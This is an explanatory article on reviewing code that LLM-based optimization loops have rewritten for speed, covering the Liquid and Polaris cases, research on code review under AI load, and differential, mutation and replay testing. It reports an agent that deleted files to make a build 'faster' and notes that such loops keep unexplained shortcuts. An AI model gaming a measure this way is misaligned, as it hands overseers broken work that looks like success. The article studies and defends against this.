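# Reviewing machine-optimized code that no person has traced in full

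## What machine-optimized code is and what code review is for

Machine-optimized code is code that an automated search has changed to improve a measured quantity, such as running time or memory use. Since early 2026, many of these searches have relied on software agents built on large language models. The agent edits the code, runs the tests, measures the result and keeps the edit if the measurement improves. It can repeat this hundreds of times without supervision. The resulting code may be faster without anyone having worked out why. Programmers normally guard against faulty changes with code review, in which a second person reads each change before it enters the shared program. When nobody has read a change closely enough to explain it, whoever accepts it has to rely on something other than a reviewer's understanding.

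### The Liquid pull request

In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, ran such a search on Liquid, a template engine he created in 2005. A template engine fills a page layout with data. Given the template `hi {{name}}` and the name "tobi", Liquid produces "hi tobi". Liquid first parses the template to work out its structure, then renders it by putting in the data. According to Shopify's introductory page for the project, *Liquid template engine*, the company designed Liquid so that users could edit templates without running their own code on its servers.

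Programmers store a project in a version-control system, which preserves every earlier state of the code. A *commit* is one recorded edit, and a *diff* shows line by line what the edit removed and added. A *pull request* is a proposal to the project's maintainers to merge one or more commits into the main version that everybody uses. A *unit test* runs one small piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the test's writer expects. A *benchmark* runs the program on a fixed workload and measures how much time or memory it uses.

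The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported the main figures in *Shopify/liquid* a day after Lütke announced them. About 120 automated experiments had led to a pull request with 93 commits, and the project had 974 unit tests to check the changes against. On the benchmark, parsing and rendering together took 53% less time and made 61% fewer object allocations. An allocation sets aside memory for a new value, such as a piece of text, which takes time both then and later, when the system reclaims the memory. Willison found the gain impressive for code that hundreds of contributors had been adjusting for 20 years. In the announcement, which Shopify's engineering blog reproduces, Lütke was more guarded and called the result "probably somewhat overfit", meaning that the new code may suit the benchmark's templates better than templates in general.

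In one change, the agent replaced the scanner that found where plain text ends and an instruction begins. The scanner matched regular expressions, which are patterns that can stand for many different strings. The new code searches for a single byte, the numeric code of one character. According to Lütke's description, the byte search is about 40% faster and cuts parse time by about 12%. The agent also wrote a new routine for reading the name and contents of each tag, because the old one had reset the scanner 878 times during the benchmark. Finally, Liquid has to turn the number 7 into the text "7" before it can print it, so the agent prepared the text for every integer from 0 to 999 in advance, which saves 267 allocations in each render.

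Some of these changes are much harder to trace than others. *Tracing* means following the code closely enough to explain why it gives the right result for every permitted input. Tracing the stored integers takes a minute, because there are a thousand fixed strings, nothing can alter them, and the old code still handles every other number. The byte search is harder to trace because it must agree with the old patterns on every template a user might write. Liquid's default parser, according to its introductory page, "will accept almost anything without error", so the permitted input includes malformed templates that happen to work today.

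Shopify had not merged Lütke's Liquid pull request, number 2056, as of mid-May 2026, the date of the latest report on it (Ubirata Online, 2026). The newest version in the copy of Liquid's release notes held by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, is 5.12.0, from March 2026, and the pull request is not among its changes. On 5 April, a contributor who opened a smaller performance proposal measured the main version at 60,811 allocations on the project's theme benchmark (cpakman, 2026, in *Performance*). Lütke's count was 62,620 before his changes and 24,530 after them (Ubirata Online, 2026), so the main version almost certainly did not contain them in April. The documentation of Keepsuit's PHP version of Liquid refers to Liquid 5.13, so a later release exists, and the pull request may have been merged since spring 2026.

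### The optimization loop

Lütke used a variant of autoresearch, a system that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had released earlier the same month. The cycle below follows programmerraja's description of Karpathy's system in *Autoresearch*, but adds a separate test step for ordinary software.

```
Measure the unchanged code. Call this score BEST.

Repeat until the run ends:
  1. READ     the instructions and the log of earlier attempts.
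  2. CHANGE   one thing in the code, and commit the edit.
  3. TEST     the program. If any test fails, revert and go to 6.
  4. MEASURE  the program on the benchmark. Call this SCORE.
  5. DECIDE   If SCORE is better than BEST, keep the commit
              and set BEST to SCORE. Otherwise revert.
  6. RECORD   the idea, the score and the outcome in the log.
```

In Lütke's run, one text file held the instructions, a script ran the tests and the benchmark, and another file held the log. The *harness* is the set of scripts, data and rules that test and score each candidate. A *batch* is the set of changes that survive one run and are offered together for acceptance.

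Step 5 depends only on the tests and the score. The agent may write down a hypothesis before each attempt, but no step checks whether the hypothesis explains the gain, so a change made for a mistaken reason is kept if the score improves. The loop also tries each candidate on top of all the changes it has kept so far, so the benefit of the fortieth change has been measured only in combination with the previous thirty-nine. If a maintainer accepts most of a batch but removes a few commits, the result is a program that the loop never tested.

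Karpathy built autoresearch to speed up the training of a small language model in nanochat, a compact codebase that one person can use to train such a model on rented hardware. According to anwarshamim01's *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, the agent may edit only one file, which is not the file that evaluates the result, and every training run lasts 300 seconds. The score is the model's error in predicting text that it did not train on. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026), a newsletter issue that relays Karpathy's own post, reports that the agent tried about 700 changes, of which about 20 worked together.

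Karpathy records the gain in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which tracks the time needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In his entry for 9 March 2026, the time falls from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, a cut of 11%, and he attributes all of that commit's improvements to autoresearch. He also made two checks that the loop had not made. The agent had worked on a model with 12 layers, and he tried its changes on one with 24. Identical training runs give slightly different scores, so he ran the final version five times, and the average was 0.2690, above the 0.2565 needed to match GPT-2.

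When the loop runs on nanochat, a badly broken training script tends to produce a worse model and lower the score, so that one number covers much of both quality and correctness. Liquid is scored on the time it takes to render a page, which does not show whether the page is right. The unit tests alone have to establish correctness there, which is why Willison thought that work of this kind would be impossible without a tried and tested suite.

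Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. According to Kahn, he answered that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. A later round supports his claim about code. He wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that this round had cut the time to 1.65 hours, partly through new model components, not only tuned settings. The difference matters to a reviewer, who can list in advance everything that a tool limited to adjusting settings might change, whereas an agent that writes code can change anything in the files it is free to edit.

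Shopify's engineering blog describes a case in which changes from the loop went through a person before reaching the main version. The engineer David Cortés wanted to shorten the 19.1-second build of Polaris, a library of interface components. (A build turns source code into a form that other programs can use.) He first told an agent only to make the build faster, and the result did not build. He then wrote the extension that Lütke later expanded and used on Liquid. At that stage, the extension kept a change if the build got faster and discarded it if the build crashed or slowed down. Under that rule, deleting files counted as an improvement as long as the build still finished, and the agent sometimes deleted many of them.

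It also found real waste. One build was producing a full set of outputs before a tool compiled everything again from the source, and one step was processing 580 component files when only 105 needed it. Cortés threw away what he called the hacks and kept the rest, which left the build 65% faster. He could sort the changes because each good one had a reason that could be stated in a sentence. His account describes only a run that ended well, and it doesn't measure how reliably he told the good changes from the hacks.

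The same caution applies to all of these figures. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classes autoresearch's nanochat speed-ups as anecdotal evidence and notes that, in general, public records of progress keep the ideas that worked and omit the failures. These cases show that such loops can produce large measured gains in real projects, but because they are success stories, they don't show how often the loops also produce faulty code.

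### What code review is for

In an ordinary code review, the author opens a pull request, and another programmer reads the diff, asks questions, requests changes, and finally approves or rejects it. The best-known purpose of review is to find defects. One kind of defect is a *regression*, where something that worked before a change no longer works after it, though programmers also use the word for a loss of speed. Liquid's release notes contain an example from before the agents. Version 5.8.2 changed how the engine compares values when it filters a list. Version 5.8.3 fixed a regression that affected empty values in the same filters, and versions 5.8.5 and 5.8.6 withdrew the change in two steps. All of these changes went through ordinary pull requests, so the process against which machine-optimized code is compared also lets some regressions into releases.

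cpakman's proposal of April 2026 shows what a careful reading can catch. Like Lütke's, it replaced regular expressions with byte-by-byte code, though in only three places and with 208 added lines, for an 11% saving in time. Several AI agents reviewed it, and they found three errors of correctness and a gap that cpakman files under security. In the old code the name of a tag ended at a hyphen, while the new code read past it. Ruby's own function for trimming spaces also removes a certain invisible character, the null byte, and the new code left it in place. A benchmark made of normal shop pages would be unlikely to expose either slip. cpakman corrected both and then wrote tests for exactly these inputs, so that anyone who changes the code later has the benefit of the review without repeating it.

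Review also spreads knowledge. Afterward, at least two people should know what the code does and why, so that either can repair it when the other is away. Reading the code does not guarantee this. In its note, METR examines a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which every record comes with its diff and a description. An agent system called Station discovered that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, an error that the human participants had missed for months even though they had the code in front of them. When a batch of changes comes from an optimization loop, nobody may ever have known what the code does or why, and the only record of the agent's reasoning is whatever the log and commit messages contain.

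Reviewers are also supposed to keep the code maintainable, so that the next person can change it. This can conflict with speed, and nanochat's maintainers tell contributors that they weigh an improvement against the harm if the change "is gnarly or it significantly bloats the code", or if it seems too esoteric. They also want changes that work for models of other sizes, so a contribution can set a record and still fall short of their standard. Ubirata Online quotes one developer, Josh Moody, who analysed the Liquid pull request and judged the quality of its code "just bad". This is one person's opinion, reported second-hand, but it concerns code quality, which neither the 974 tests nor the benchmark was built to measure.

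Lastly, review assigns responsibility. Each approval records who gave it, and when the program fails, that person is expected to know something about the change or at least to answer for having let it in. In *nanochat*, Karpathy (2025) requires contributors to declare any part to which a language model contributed substantially and which they did not write or "do not fully understand". They may still submit such code, but the maintainer knows about it when deciding whether to accept it.

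Ordinarily, one person's reading serves all of these purposes, so there has been little need to ask which of them depend on it. With machine-optimized code, each purpose has to be considered separately. A defect is a difference in what the program does, and people can look for differences by running the program, or prove that there are none, without understanding why the code is fast. Shared knowledge and maintainability concern what people can do with the code afterwards, and test results don't directly supply either. Somebody has to be responsible, though that responsibility might attach to the choice of tests and the decision to release instead of to each line. *Trust infrastructure* here means the tests, proofs, benchmarks, release controls and monitoring that justify accepting code without tracing it. Which of the reviewer's jobs can it do, and how well?

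## Why reading the changes stops working

Reading a machine-optimized batch in full can fail for four reasons. There may be too many changes to read, the changes may affect one another, there may be no argument for them that a reviewer could check, and the fast code may be hard to read. A team can have any one of these problems without the others, and fixing one may not help with the rest. For example, adding reviewers helps when there are too many changes, but it doesn't supply a missing argument.

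### Volume

If we assume that a reviewer needs an average of 15 minutes per change, the 93 commits of the Liquid pull request take about 23 hours to review, or roughly three working days with no time for anything else. The actual time varies by change, with the table of stored integers taking far less than 15 minutes and the new byte search far more.

Some runs produce less to read. Karpathy's agent kept about 20 of its 700 attempts, which would take five hours to read at the same pace. But an agent can start another run as soon as the last one ends. If a team's loops produce changes faster than its people can read them, the queue of unread changes keeps growing, and the team has to slow the loops or read less.

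### Interaction

Two changes can each be right alone and wrong together. Imagine a program that prints the number of items in a shopping cart, and two changes that both make it faster:

```
Original   text = new_string(7)      makes a fresh "7" every time
           text = text + " items"    builds a second, longer string

Change A   text = STORED[7]          fetches one shared "7"
Change B   text.append(" items")     lengthens the string in place
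```

With change A alone, the program fetches the shared "7", builds a new string from it and leaves the shared one intact. With change B alone, it lengthens a string that nothing else uses. With both, the first page correctly shows "7 items", but the program has also changed the shared "7" to "7 items", so the second page shows "7 items items". Liquid's stored integers are safe from this fault because nothing can alter them. In general, though, a reviewer who reads only the diff of change B sees no sign of change A.

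Ninety-three changes form 93 × 92 ÷ 2 = 4,278 pairs. At one minute per pair, a reviewer would need 71 hours to check them. Most pairs involve unrelated parts of the program and can be dismissed, but the reviewer must first know what data each change touches. Some faults appear only when three changes are combined, and there are 129,766 ways to choose three from 93.

The optimization loop gives some protection here. Change A is already in the program when change B arrives, so a test that prints the same number twice will fail, although one that prints it only once will pass. A reviewer can also read the finished program instead of the separate diffs, which shows both lines together and skips edits that later commits have overwritten. But this combines 93 small steps, each with its own description, into one large change.

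### Missing reasons

The author of an ordinary pull request usually has an argument for it. A programmer might write that a function is slow because it builds the same list twice, and that the list can't change in between, so building it once is enough. The reviewer can check the weakest step of that argument by looking for something that does change the list. An optimization loop can keep an edit without any such argument.

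The agent may still have explained the change in its commit message. Suppose it wrote "searching for a byte is faster than matching a pattern". That may be true in general, even though most of the gain here comes from leaving out a check for malformed tags. A reviewer who examined only the explanation would find it sound and miss the omitted check. The loop tends to produce omissions like this because doing less work is one of the easiest ways to make code faster. It keeps any omission that the tests don't cover, as it did with the files that the Polaris agent deleted.

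An explanation written afterwards can still be useful, depending on what it has to establish. To learn why the code is faster, somebody has to undo the supposed cause and measure again. But an argument that the new code gives the same output as the old is valid or invalid regardless of who wrote it or when, so an agent can draft one after the run and a person can check it. The missing reason then creates extra work for the reviewer, who has to obtain and check an argument that a human author would normally have supplied.

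### Opaque form

Programmers keep code readable with abstractions, which are named parts that hide detail. A reader who sees a call to a function named `parse_tag` can follow the surrounding code without thinking about individual characters. Much optimization consists of removing abstractions, because they often slow the program down. Each may add a function call, a temporary object or a check that another part has already made.

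For example, a one-line regular expression specifies which strings match. When byte-by-byte code replaces it, the reader has to work out which strings match from what the code does at each character.

A line that stores a result may be short and clear, but nobody can judge it without knowing the rest of the program, because it is correct only if every other part that could change the answer also discards the stored copy. Compilers also produce code that few people could follow, but programmers still maintain the readable source, whereas the output of an optimization loop replaces it.

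People wrote opaque, fast code long before agents did, usually in a few places where speed mattered most. At least one person had to understand that code well enough to write it.

### What reviewers find when they do read

Reading changes never caught every defect, even in code that people wrote for other people. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Microsoft. They interviewed 17 developers from 16 product teams and watched them review code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Among the programmers, 44% said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects. Only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects, and most of those pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Comments about making code cleaner or more readable were twice as common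 as comments about defects.

A count of comments doesn't show how many defects the reviewers missed, or how many the code's authors had removed because they knew a colleague would look. The sample also comes from one company, and only from discussions with at least two comments. Still, Bacchelli and Bird's interviews suggest why deep defects were rare among the comments. The developers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and the surveyed programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that required the most understanding. Of those surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper.

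When the Microsoft reviewers didn't understand a change, they read its description, ran the code or asked the author, often in person. These remedies work less well for a machine-optimized batch. Nobody is familiar with the new code, and the description may not give the real reason for the change. A reviewer can question the agent, but its answer may also be an explanation composed after the fact.

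### What happens to review when the load grows

Researchers have begun to measure what organisations do when agents produce more code than people can comfortably read. The most detailed evidence comes from one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each developer's monthly total before and after adoption, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for wider trends. Output per developer eventually doubled.

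Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The table gives He and colleagues' figures for the share of all pull requests that received each kind of review.

| Kind of review | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
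| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Approving without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to read the code, since a good change may need no comment. But if reviewers had read every change as closely as before, the number of reviews with comments should have risen with the number of pull requests.

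Other results from the same company are evidence against a collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. He and colleagues also compared AI-authored changes with others by the same person in the same month. They adjusted for size because larger changes attract more review attention, citing Google's 2018 case study of its own reviews. AI-authored changes were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

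The steady rate of reversals has at least two explanations. The lost human reviews may have been catching few serious defects, which would fit what Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft. Or new faults may have gone unnoticed so far, since a team can only undo a change after someone has seen the damage and connected it to that change. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and read the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their figures on review coverage describe one company over time, so they don't isolate the effect of AI. That company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on its developers' use of the tools.

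Harvard University economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton compared companies before and after each adopted AI tools, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering work. The data cover more than 700,000 employees at more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). After adopting agents, companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the rate at which they completed features showed no statistically significant change. UA.News reports in *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* that the features did not become larger or more complex either, so more ambitious work doesn't explain the lack of a significant gain.

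The extra work went into review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers wrote 35% more comments per pull request and sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests for correction, and the proportion of employees who reviewed code grew by 14%. AI tools wrote only about 23% of the review comments.

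On average, people in these companies examined pull requests more, and the pull requests waited for their review, whereas much of the added work at He and colleagues' company bypassed human reviewers. Both are possible responses to a shortage of reading time. Chen and Stratton's evidence is limited because companies chose when to adopt agents, and 95% had done so by the end of the period, leaving few non-adopters for comparison. Many companies were also still working out how to use agents. Jellyfish, which has a commercial interest in the subject, wrote of an earlier version of the study, covering 100,000 engineers, that code quality did not seem to be suffering.

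*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates how easily AI effort can replace human effort in producing released software. The elasticity of substitution between two inputs is zero when they are useful only in fixed proportions, and rises as one more easily replaces the other. The paper's estimate is 0.25, so a large increase in machine-written code yields few extra releases unless people also do more work.

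Evidence from public projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI-related code from 224 organisations on GitHub. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

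In the open-source sample of *On Autopilot?* (2026), by contrast, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review. Merge speed is not a clear sign of review either. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, though pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments. These averages mix easy and hard tasks, which may be why they differ from the 20% delay that He and colleagues found among changes by the same author.

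AI assistance with reading hasn't clearly solved the problem either. In the developer survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of those who answered the question used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but the results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty caused by volume. The survey can't show that the tools are useless, however, because the people with the longest queues may rely on them most.

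All of this evidence concerns AI-written code in general. He and colleagues, for example, report results for features, bug fixes and maintenance, but not for performance work. There is much less evidence on machine-optimized code, and most of it comes from single cases, such as the errors that reviewers found in cpakman's proposal and the hacks that Cortés removed from his build. Optimized code is probably harder to read than an ordinary feature, for the reasons given above. But it is easier to check in one respect, because it is supposed to do exactly what the old version did, while a new feature has no earlier version to match.

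### Mistaken confidence

A reviewer can also read a whole change and wrongly believe they understand it. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis explains how in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026). A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the attempt will most likely fail. When an agent writes the change and it passes the automated tests, that check is gone, and the reviewer has no objective sign of whether they have understood it.

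Reviewers must therefore judge their own understanding, and Spinellis cites psychological research suggesting that people do this badly. In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people with little skill overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. In the "illusion of explanatory depth", people think they understand a mechanism better than they do. The original study of this illusion tested how well students could explain devices such as a sewing machine or a can opener. A reviewer of optimized code could take a similar test by predicting the output for an awkward input before running the program.

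The code itself may add to the reviewer's confidence. Spinellis argues that when a person makes a mistake, a reviewer who thinks differently has a good chance of noticing it. A language model produces likely sequences of text, so even its faulty code tends to look plausible. He adds that people who work with automated systems accept wrong suggestions and overlook problems the system didn't flag, a tendency known as automation bias. A missing check in a batch of optimizations is one such unflagged problem, and no line on the screen draws attention to it.

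*Automation complacency* is a related weakness, in which people watch an automated system less closely because it is usually right. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in sixty changes has some reason to expect the sixty-first to be sound, and may read it faster. If only one change in the batch is bad, reading faster will seem justified until the reviewer reaches that change. Reading less closely can be sensible when time is short, provided the reviewer knows how closely they have read.

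Spinellis's essay applies findings from other fields to programming and includes no experiment on code reviewers. The survey evidence on confidence is also weak. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites a survey of more than two hundred technology leaders in which 92% were confident that AI-generated code was ready for production and 81% reported more production problems linked to it. A vendor commissioned the survey, and the answers are the leaders' own impressions.

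### What a team loses when nobody understands the code

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers' theory of a program matters more than the code and documentation they produce. He used "theory" to mean a working knowledge of how the program relates to its task, why each part is as it is, and how a new demand could fit into the existing design. He thought no documentation could fully convey this knowledge.

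Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular machine, which one group wrote and a second group had to extend. The second group had the full code, the documentation and the first group's advice, yet in several cases it proposed additions that would have spoiled the design. The first group saw the problem at once and could suggest simple solutions that used what was already there. Years later, other programmers had taken over without that guidance, and their additions had made the original design ineffective. This is one man's account of a few projects, but it describes damage that tests would not reveal, because the compiler could pass them all while becoming steadily harder to change.

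When a machine optimizes code, programmers lose only part of their theory of the program. Shopify's programmers still know what Liquid is for and how templates should behave. They may not know why the fast version gives the same results or what assumptions it depends on, which matters when somebody has to repair or extend it.

Suppose a merchant reports that a template worked before the batch but now prints the wrong text. A maintainer can find the responsible commit without understanding the code, by testing the version halfway through the batch and repeating this in whichever half contains the fault. For 93 commits, this takes at most seven tests if the fault appears every time. But if two changes cause the fault together, the search ends at the later one, whose diff may look harmless.

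Knowing which commit caused a failure doesn't tell the maintainer how to fix it. Removing the commit may break later ones that depend on it. The maintainer can add an exception for the failing template, but can't tell which other templates fail for the same reason without knowing which assumptions the fast code relies on. So either someone traces at least that part of the code while users wait for a fix, or the maintainer goes back to the *reference version*, the older, readable implementation, and gives up the gain in speed.

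Extending the program can cause more trouble, because a mistake may not cause an immediate failure. Suppose Liquid's programmers want to allow a new character in tag names. In the readable version, they might change one pattern. In the fast version, the rule for where a name ends may be spread over the scanner, the routine that reads tags, and a shortcut for common cases. A programmer who lacks the theory changes the one place they found and leaves the old rule in the others.

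There is some direct evidence that AI assistance can weaken understanding. *Vibe Coding* cites a randomised trial that Anthropic, an AI company, published in January 2026, in which junior engineers with AI assistance finished slightly faster but scored markedly lower on a comprehension quiz. However, He et al. cite a controlled experiment by Markus Borg and others that found no penalty when later developers extended code that people had written with AI help. Neither study covers code that a search had rewritten for speed, where readability may have had no effect on which changes the search kept.

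A team can avoid some of these problems by adding each new feature to the reference version and running the optimization loop again. The new run may produce quite different code, so the team has to check all of it again. The team also has to keep the reference version up to date, because going back to a version that lacks the past year's features would break the templates that use them.

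## Behavioural tests against the old version

An optimization should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so the old code can serve as the *oracle*, the source that decides whether an output is correct, for every input. For a new feature, a person usually has to work out the right answer for each test, which limits how many tests a team can write. To check an optimized version of a template engine such as Liquid, a tester can run any template through the old engine and record the output. A computer can produce a million expected answers this way overnight, whereas Liquid had 974 unit tests after 20 years.

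### Running both versions

*Differential testing* means running two versions of a program on the same input and checking for differences in their behaviour. For machine-optimized code, the two versions are the reference and the optimized one.

```
For each input:
  1. RESET    both versions to the same stored data, clock
              and random seed.
  2. RUN      the reference version. Record its output and
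              its side effects.
  3. RUN      the optimized version on the same input, and
              record the same things.
  4. COMPARE  the two records. If they match, take the next input.
  5. SHRINK   the input. Delete part of it and run both again.
              If they still differ, keep the shorter input.
              Otherwise put the part back and delete another.
  6. REPORT   the shortest input on which they differ.
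```

A side effect is anything the program changes apart from the answer it returns, such as a database record, a file or an email. Testers who compare only the answers can miss a fault. In the shopping-cart example, where two changes together corrupt a shared "7", the first page is correct and only the stored text is wrong. Resetting the program before every page, as in step 1, can hide the same fault because it repairs the stored text before the second page uses it. Testers should also treat a sequence of pages as one input, with no reset in between.

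Shrinking the input saves a person a lot of reading. If the two versions give different results for a 400-line shop page, a few hundred automatic deletions may reduce it to one tag with a hyphen in its name that still triggers the difference. Reviewers found this kind of error in cpakman's proposal.

A mismatch doesn't show which version is wrong. If the bug is in the old version, the team can fix it there first and then keep requiring an exact match. If both versions have the same bug, their outputs match and the comparison misses it.

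The team should keep the reference version after the optimized one ships. When a merchant reports a wrong page, running the template through both versions shows within seconds whether the batch caused the problem. The next optimization run also needs the reference version as a fixed standard. If testers compare each new version only with the previous fast one, the small differences they accept can add up. Ten runs that each move a number by 0.1% can together move it by about 1%.

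### Where the inputs come from

Unit tests, which use hand-picked inputs and answers, are good at catching old bugs that return, because programmers often add a test when they fix a bug. They miss cases that nobody thought of, including any that the optimization created.

A *property-based test* checks a rule that should hold for every input, using inputs that a tool generates at random. For Liquid, one rule might be that a template without any tags comes out unchanged. If the team has a reference version, the strongest rule it can use is that both versions print the same thing. These tests find odd combinations that a person would be unlikely to write, such as a loop inside a condition inside another loop. They miss whatever the generator can't produce, so a generator that makes only well-formed templates will never test how Liquid handles malformed ones.

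A *metamorphic test* runs the program on two related inputs and checks the relation between the outputs. For example, `{{name}}` and `{{ name }}` should print the same text. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it also works for features that the reference version lacks. It misses faults that affect both inputs equally, such as the engine printing nothing for either tag.

*Fuzzing* runs a program on a huge number of random or damaged inputs, usually to look for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new parts, and changes them further. A fuzzer that inserts stray bytes would have a good chance of producing the null byte that the new code in cpakman's proposal failed to trim. But that fault gives a wrong answer without a crash, so the fuzzer would find it only if it also ran the reference version and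 compared the outputs. Fuzzing is weaker when the program processes only inputs that meet a strict condition, such as having a correct checksum.

*Traffic replay* takes requests that real users sent and runs them through both versions. It covers common requests in about the proportions in which people make them, including habits that the programmers never knew about. It misses next month's new templates and anything that happens only in the busiest week of the year, unless the recording includes that week. Testers also have to protect personal data in the recordings and stop the replay from sending emails or charging cards a second time. (A team can instead copy requests to the new version as they arrive, which belongs with staged release.)

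### Whether the tests would detect a fault

A passing test suite is reassuring only if it would have failed on faulty code. *Mutation testing* measures this. A tool makes one small deliberate error in the program, producing a *mutant*, and runs the tests. The suite detects the mutant if at least one test fails. The tool repeats this with many errors and reports the share of mutants detected.

Suppose the code that prints stored integers looks like the first line below. In Ruby, which Liquid is written in, position −1 in a list means the last item.

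```
Optimized   if n >= 0 and n <= 999 then STORED[n] else convert(n)

Mutant A    changes 999 to 1000       prints nothing for 1000
Mutant B    removes the test n >= 0   prints "999" for -1
Mutant C    changes 999 to 998        prints the right text for
                                      every number
```

Only a test that prints 1000 detects mutant A, and only one that prints a negative number detects mutant B. No test of the output can detect mutant C, because the only change is that 999 takes the slower route. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and should leave it out of the score, but someone may first have to work out that it is equivalent.

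The example also shows why the tool should mutate the optimized code as well as the reference version. The old code converted every integer in the same way, so its testers had no reason to include 999 or 1000. Optimizations often add shortcuts like this one, each with its own boundary. A suite that detected nearly every mutant of the old code may therefore miss many mutants of the new code.

If the test suite takes a minute to run, mutation testing with a thousand mutants takes about 17 hours on one machine, so a team might mutate only the lines that the batch changed. Most tools imitate small slips, such as a wrong comparison, so a high score is weaker evidence that the suite would catch larger mistakes, such as a false assumption that a template never changes while the program is rendering it.

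A good suite helps an agent only if the agent runs the relevant tests. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) studied this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, using a small open model compressed to run on an ordinary computer. The model's patches (proposed edits) broke 562 of 9,245 tests that had passed before (6.1%). Giving the agent a list of the tests connected to each file lowered this to 1.8%, while telling it to write tests first, without the list, raised it to 9.9%. Even with the list, about a third of patches broke at least one test, so the list mainly prevented the worst damage.

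Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, studied optimization itself by giving agents 102 tasks from GSO, a benchmark in which the agent has to speed up part of a real Python project. Hidden tests then check the result's behaviour. With GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, the code passed on 88% to 96% of tasks, depending on the set-up. On 100 tasks from a similar benchmark, SWE-fficiency-Lite, the range was 80% to 93%.

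Deng and colleagues also compared a loop that gave the agent only its code's speed with one that added the results of relevant tests. Adding the test results raised the pass rate from 91% to 96% on GSO and from 80% to 93% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. About 4% of the GSO tasks still failed, so running the relevant tests did not guarantee that the code would pass tests the agent had never seen.

### What a clean run proves

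Suppose the two versions differ on an unknown share *p* of real requests. A tester picks *n* requests at random, and the versions agree on all of them. Each request had a 1 − *p* chance of agreement, so the chance of *n* agreements was (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5%.

```
(1 − p)^n      = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p)  = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p              ≈ 3 / n          because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p
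```

If a million replayed requests produce no mismatch, the statistical *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the mismatch rate of about 3 in a million. For a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that still allows up to about 300 wrong answers a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the tester would need 300 million clean requests, or three days of traffic.

Those 300 wrong answers might also all go to a few users. A shop that sends 100 of the day's 100 million requests has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a million. If it is absent, the new version could break every page of that shop and the test would not detect it.

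The formula assumes the requests are independent. If a million requests use only 20,000 templates, and a fault depends on the template, the tester has tried about 20,000 cases and repeated most of them. Tests of the same code also tend to fail together. In the experiment by Alonso and colleagues, a single patch caused 322 of the 562 failures.

Liquid's 974 tests don't support a bound of this kind, because people chose them instead of sampling requests at random. If they were a random sample, the rule would give an upper limit of 3/974, or about 0.3%, which is some 300,000 wrong answers a day at the same volume. Suppose that 5% of requests involve a tag name with a hyphen, that the new code gets all of them wrong, and that none of the tests contains such a name. Every test would pass, but the true error rate would be more than 15 times that limit.

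Hand-written tests can be far more useful than the same number of random requests. One test with a null byte checks behaviour that a million requests for ordinary shop pages might never trigger. The tests give good evidence about the cases people thought to include, but they don't provide an error rate for other inputs.

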